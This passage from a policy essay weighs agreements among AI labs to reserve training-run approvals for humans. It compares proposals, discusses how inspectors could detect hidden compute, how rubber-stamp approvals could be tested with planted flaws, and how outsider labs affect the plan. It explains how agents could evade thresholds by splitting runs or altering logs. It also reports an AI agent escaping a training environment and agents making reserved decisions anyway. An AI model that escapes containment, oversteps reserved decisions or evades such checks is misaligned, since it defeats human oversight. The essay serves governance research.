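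Even an imperfect limit on AI capability could make approvals easier to keep. Suppose two companies both have to stop at the same capability level until they can monitor their models better. A company that skips its approvals and gets there three weeks early can sell the better model for those three weeks, but it can't move further ahead unless its monitoring is also ready sooner. It therefore gains much less from skipping approvals than it would without the limit.

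### Publishing a list of reserved decisions

None of the proposals so far includes a list of the decisions that people should keep. Pistillo and colleagues want each company to supply its own. Under their proposed standard, a company would disclose:

- which go/no-go decisions it reserves for people
- how it makes sure that approvers form their own judgment, for example by reporting how many planted flawed proposals they reject
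- every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway

A US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would develop the standard. Companies would report confidentially to the government, publicly in their safety reports, or both. Independent or government assessors would examine these reports.

A company could comply by disclosing that it reserves no decisions for people. The standard would still be useful, because companies that want to match each other's restraint have to know which decisions the others have reserved. California already requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that included its list in its framework would be bound by it until it revised the framework. The standard should also require notice before a company removes a decision from its list. Otherwise, a company could hand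 a decision to AI the day after its annual report and have no breach to disclose.

It is hard to write a good list of the decisions people must make. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk of an intelligence explosion. If a company requires human approval for every training run above a certain size, its agents can do much of the same research in several runs just below that size. A vaguer rule, such as requiring approval for "important" runs, lets each company decide which runs are important.

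Pistillo and colleagues suggest another useful measure: how much computing power agents may use on experiments without permission. An agreement could cap this total as well as the size of a single run. Splitting a large run into ten small ones would then use just as much of the allowance.

| Proposal | What people would keep | Who would check | What binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Approving and assisting when AI copies or improves itself | Nobody named | Nothing |
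| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | No particular decision | Not specified | Nothing, and the offer depends on others slowing down |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No particular decision | Depends on tools that don't exist yet | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Board oversight of safety controls | Internal teams, external auditors and board committees | A voluntary promise with dates |
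| Apollo Research's disclosure standard, November 2026 | Whatever each company lists | Independent or government assessors | Nothing unless a government adopts it |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | No particular decision | Not specified | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human oversight, with details to be negotiated | Independent checks of some kind | Nothing yet |

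### What an inspector could see

Large training runs are hard to hide completely, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. But an inspector who can see that a data centre is busy can't necessarily tell what it is doing. Suppose a large run uses a tenth of a company's chips for 60 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of the company's computing, the other 5% could do the same run in 120 days. If training then becomes thirty times more efficient, as in Forethought's example, the 60-day run needs only a third of a percent of the chips, and inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing to rule it out.

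Employees may be better placed to notice an unapproved run. A secret run involving a hundred engineers is risky for the company because any of them could report it, and many staff have already signed a public statement about pacing. But as agents take over the work, fewer people need to know about each run, so automation leaves fewer witnesses while also making cheating more profitable. An agreement could require logs that agents can't alter and protect the staff who still have access to them.

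A signature is easy to check but is weak evidence of judgment. An inspector can look at who approved a run, when they received the proposal and when they signed, and can test whether the run would have started without that approval. These checks would expose an executive who approves a hundred-page plan in two minutes, but not one who leaves it unopened for three days and then signs. A better test is to plant flaws in proposals and see whether the approver catches them. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have tried this kind of test on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Companies that set their own tests will be tempted to plant easy flaws, so an agreement would need somebody else to write the tests.

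A minimum waiting period is easier to verify. If every company had to wait three days between receiving a proposal for a large run and starting it, a company whose approver skimmed the proposal could start no sooner than one whose approver read it carefully. This would remove the competitive reason to skim, though it wouldn't make anyone read the proposal. *Comprehension Audits* mentions a related proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

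To test approvers properly, inspectors would have to see training plans, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Reporting in confidence to a government reduces this problem within one country, but an American company seems less likely to open its plans to Chinese inspectors, or a Chinese company to American ones. Under an international agreement, countries may let each other check only waiting periods and total computing.

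Even perfect checking achieves little if cheating has no consequences. Stopping chip deliveries to a company that cheats would probably hurt it more than a fine. Nvidia, the leading supplier, has signed the White House accord, but the accord does not provide for stopping deliveries.

### Companies outside the agreement

The best argument against an agreement is that it slows only the companies that join. Careful companies are the most likely to sign and to keep their word, so the lead could pass to developers that take fewer precautions. No Chinese company signed the White House accord. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. This gives Anthropic a reason to make its offer to slow down conditional on what others do.

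How serious this is depends on how much the approvals slow the members. Take the earlier 180-day cycle with 3.6 days of approvals, and suppose that the members are six months ahead of an outsider that skips them. If the outsider has equally fast agents and as many chips, it catches up as follows:

| Speed of all other work | Outsider's advantage in speed | Time to close a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
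| 1x | 2% | About 25 years |
| 10x | 20% | About two and a half years |
| 100x | Threefold | About three months |

An outsider that is six months behind would usually have worse agents, and often fewer chips, so it would need longer. If 60-day training runs set the pace, its speed advantage would be at most 6%, and catching up would take more than eight years even if its agents worked instantly. But an outsider can catch up much faster by stealing a model or by training its own on the outputs of a better one (distillation). Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would become more important if the leaders reached an agreement.

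The same figures support the best argument for such an agreement, which is that keeping people in charge of a few decisions delays research far less than a pause and, for now, gives companies outside the agreement very little advantage. Few companies would have to agree, and they have begun to share information that they used to keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, and Kaplan published Anthropic's scores twelve days later. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin). A company that has paused alone should find it easier to accept a few days' delay that its main rivals share.

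I think the case for an agreement is stronger while agents speed up the rest of the work by about ten times or less. At a hundred times, a six-month lead might protect the members for only a few months, and they would then have to bring the outsiders into the agreement or shorten their approvals. They can't wait until then to arrange the checking, because inspectors, logs and tests take time to set up.

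The agreement could let members drop the approvals if an outsider came within, say, two months of them. That would make joining less risky, but it would also give any member that wanted to leave a reason to exaggerate how close the outsider was. So someone other than the members would have to measure the gap, using tests that cover reinforcement learning as well as perplexity.
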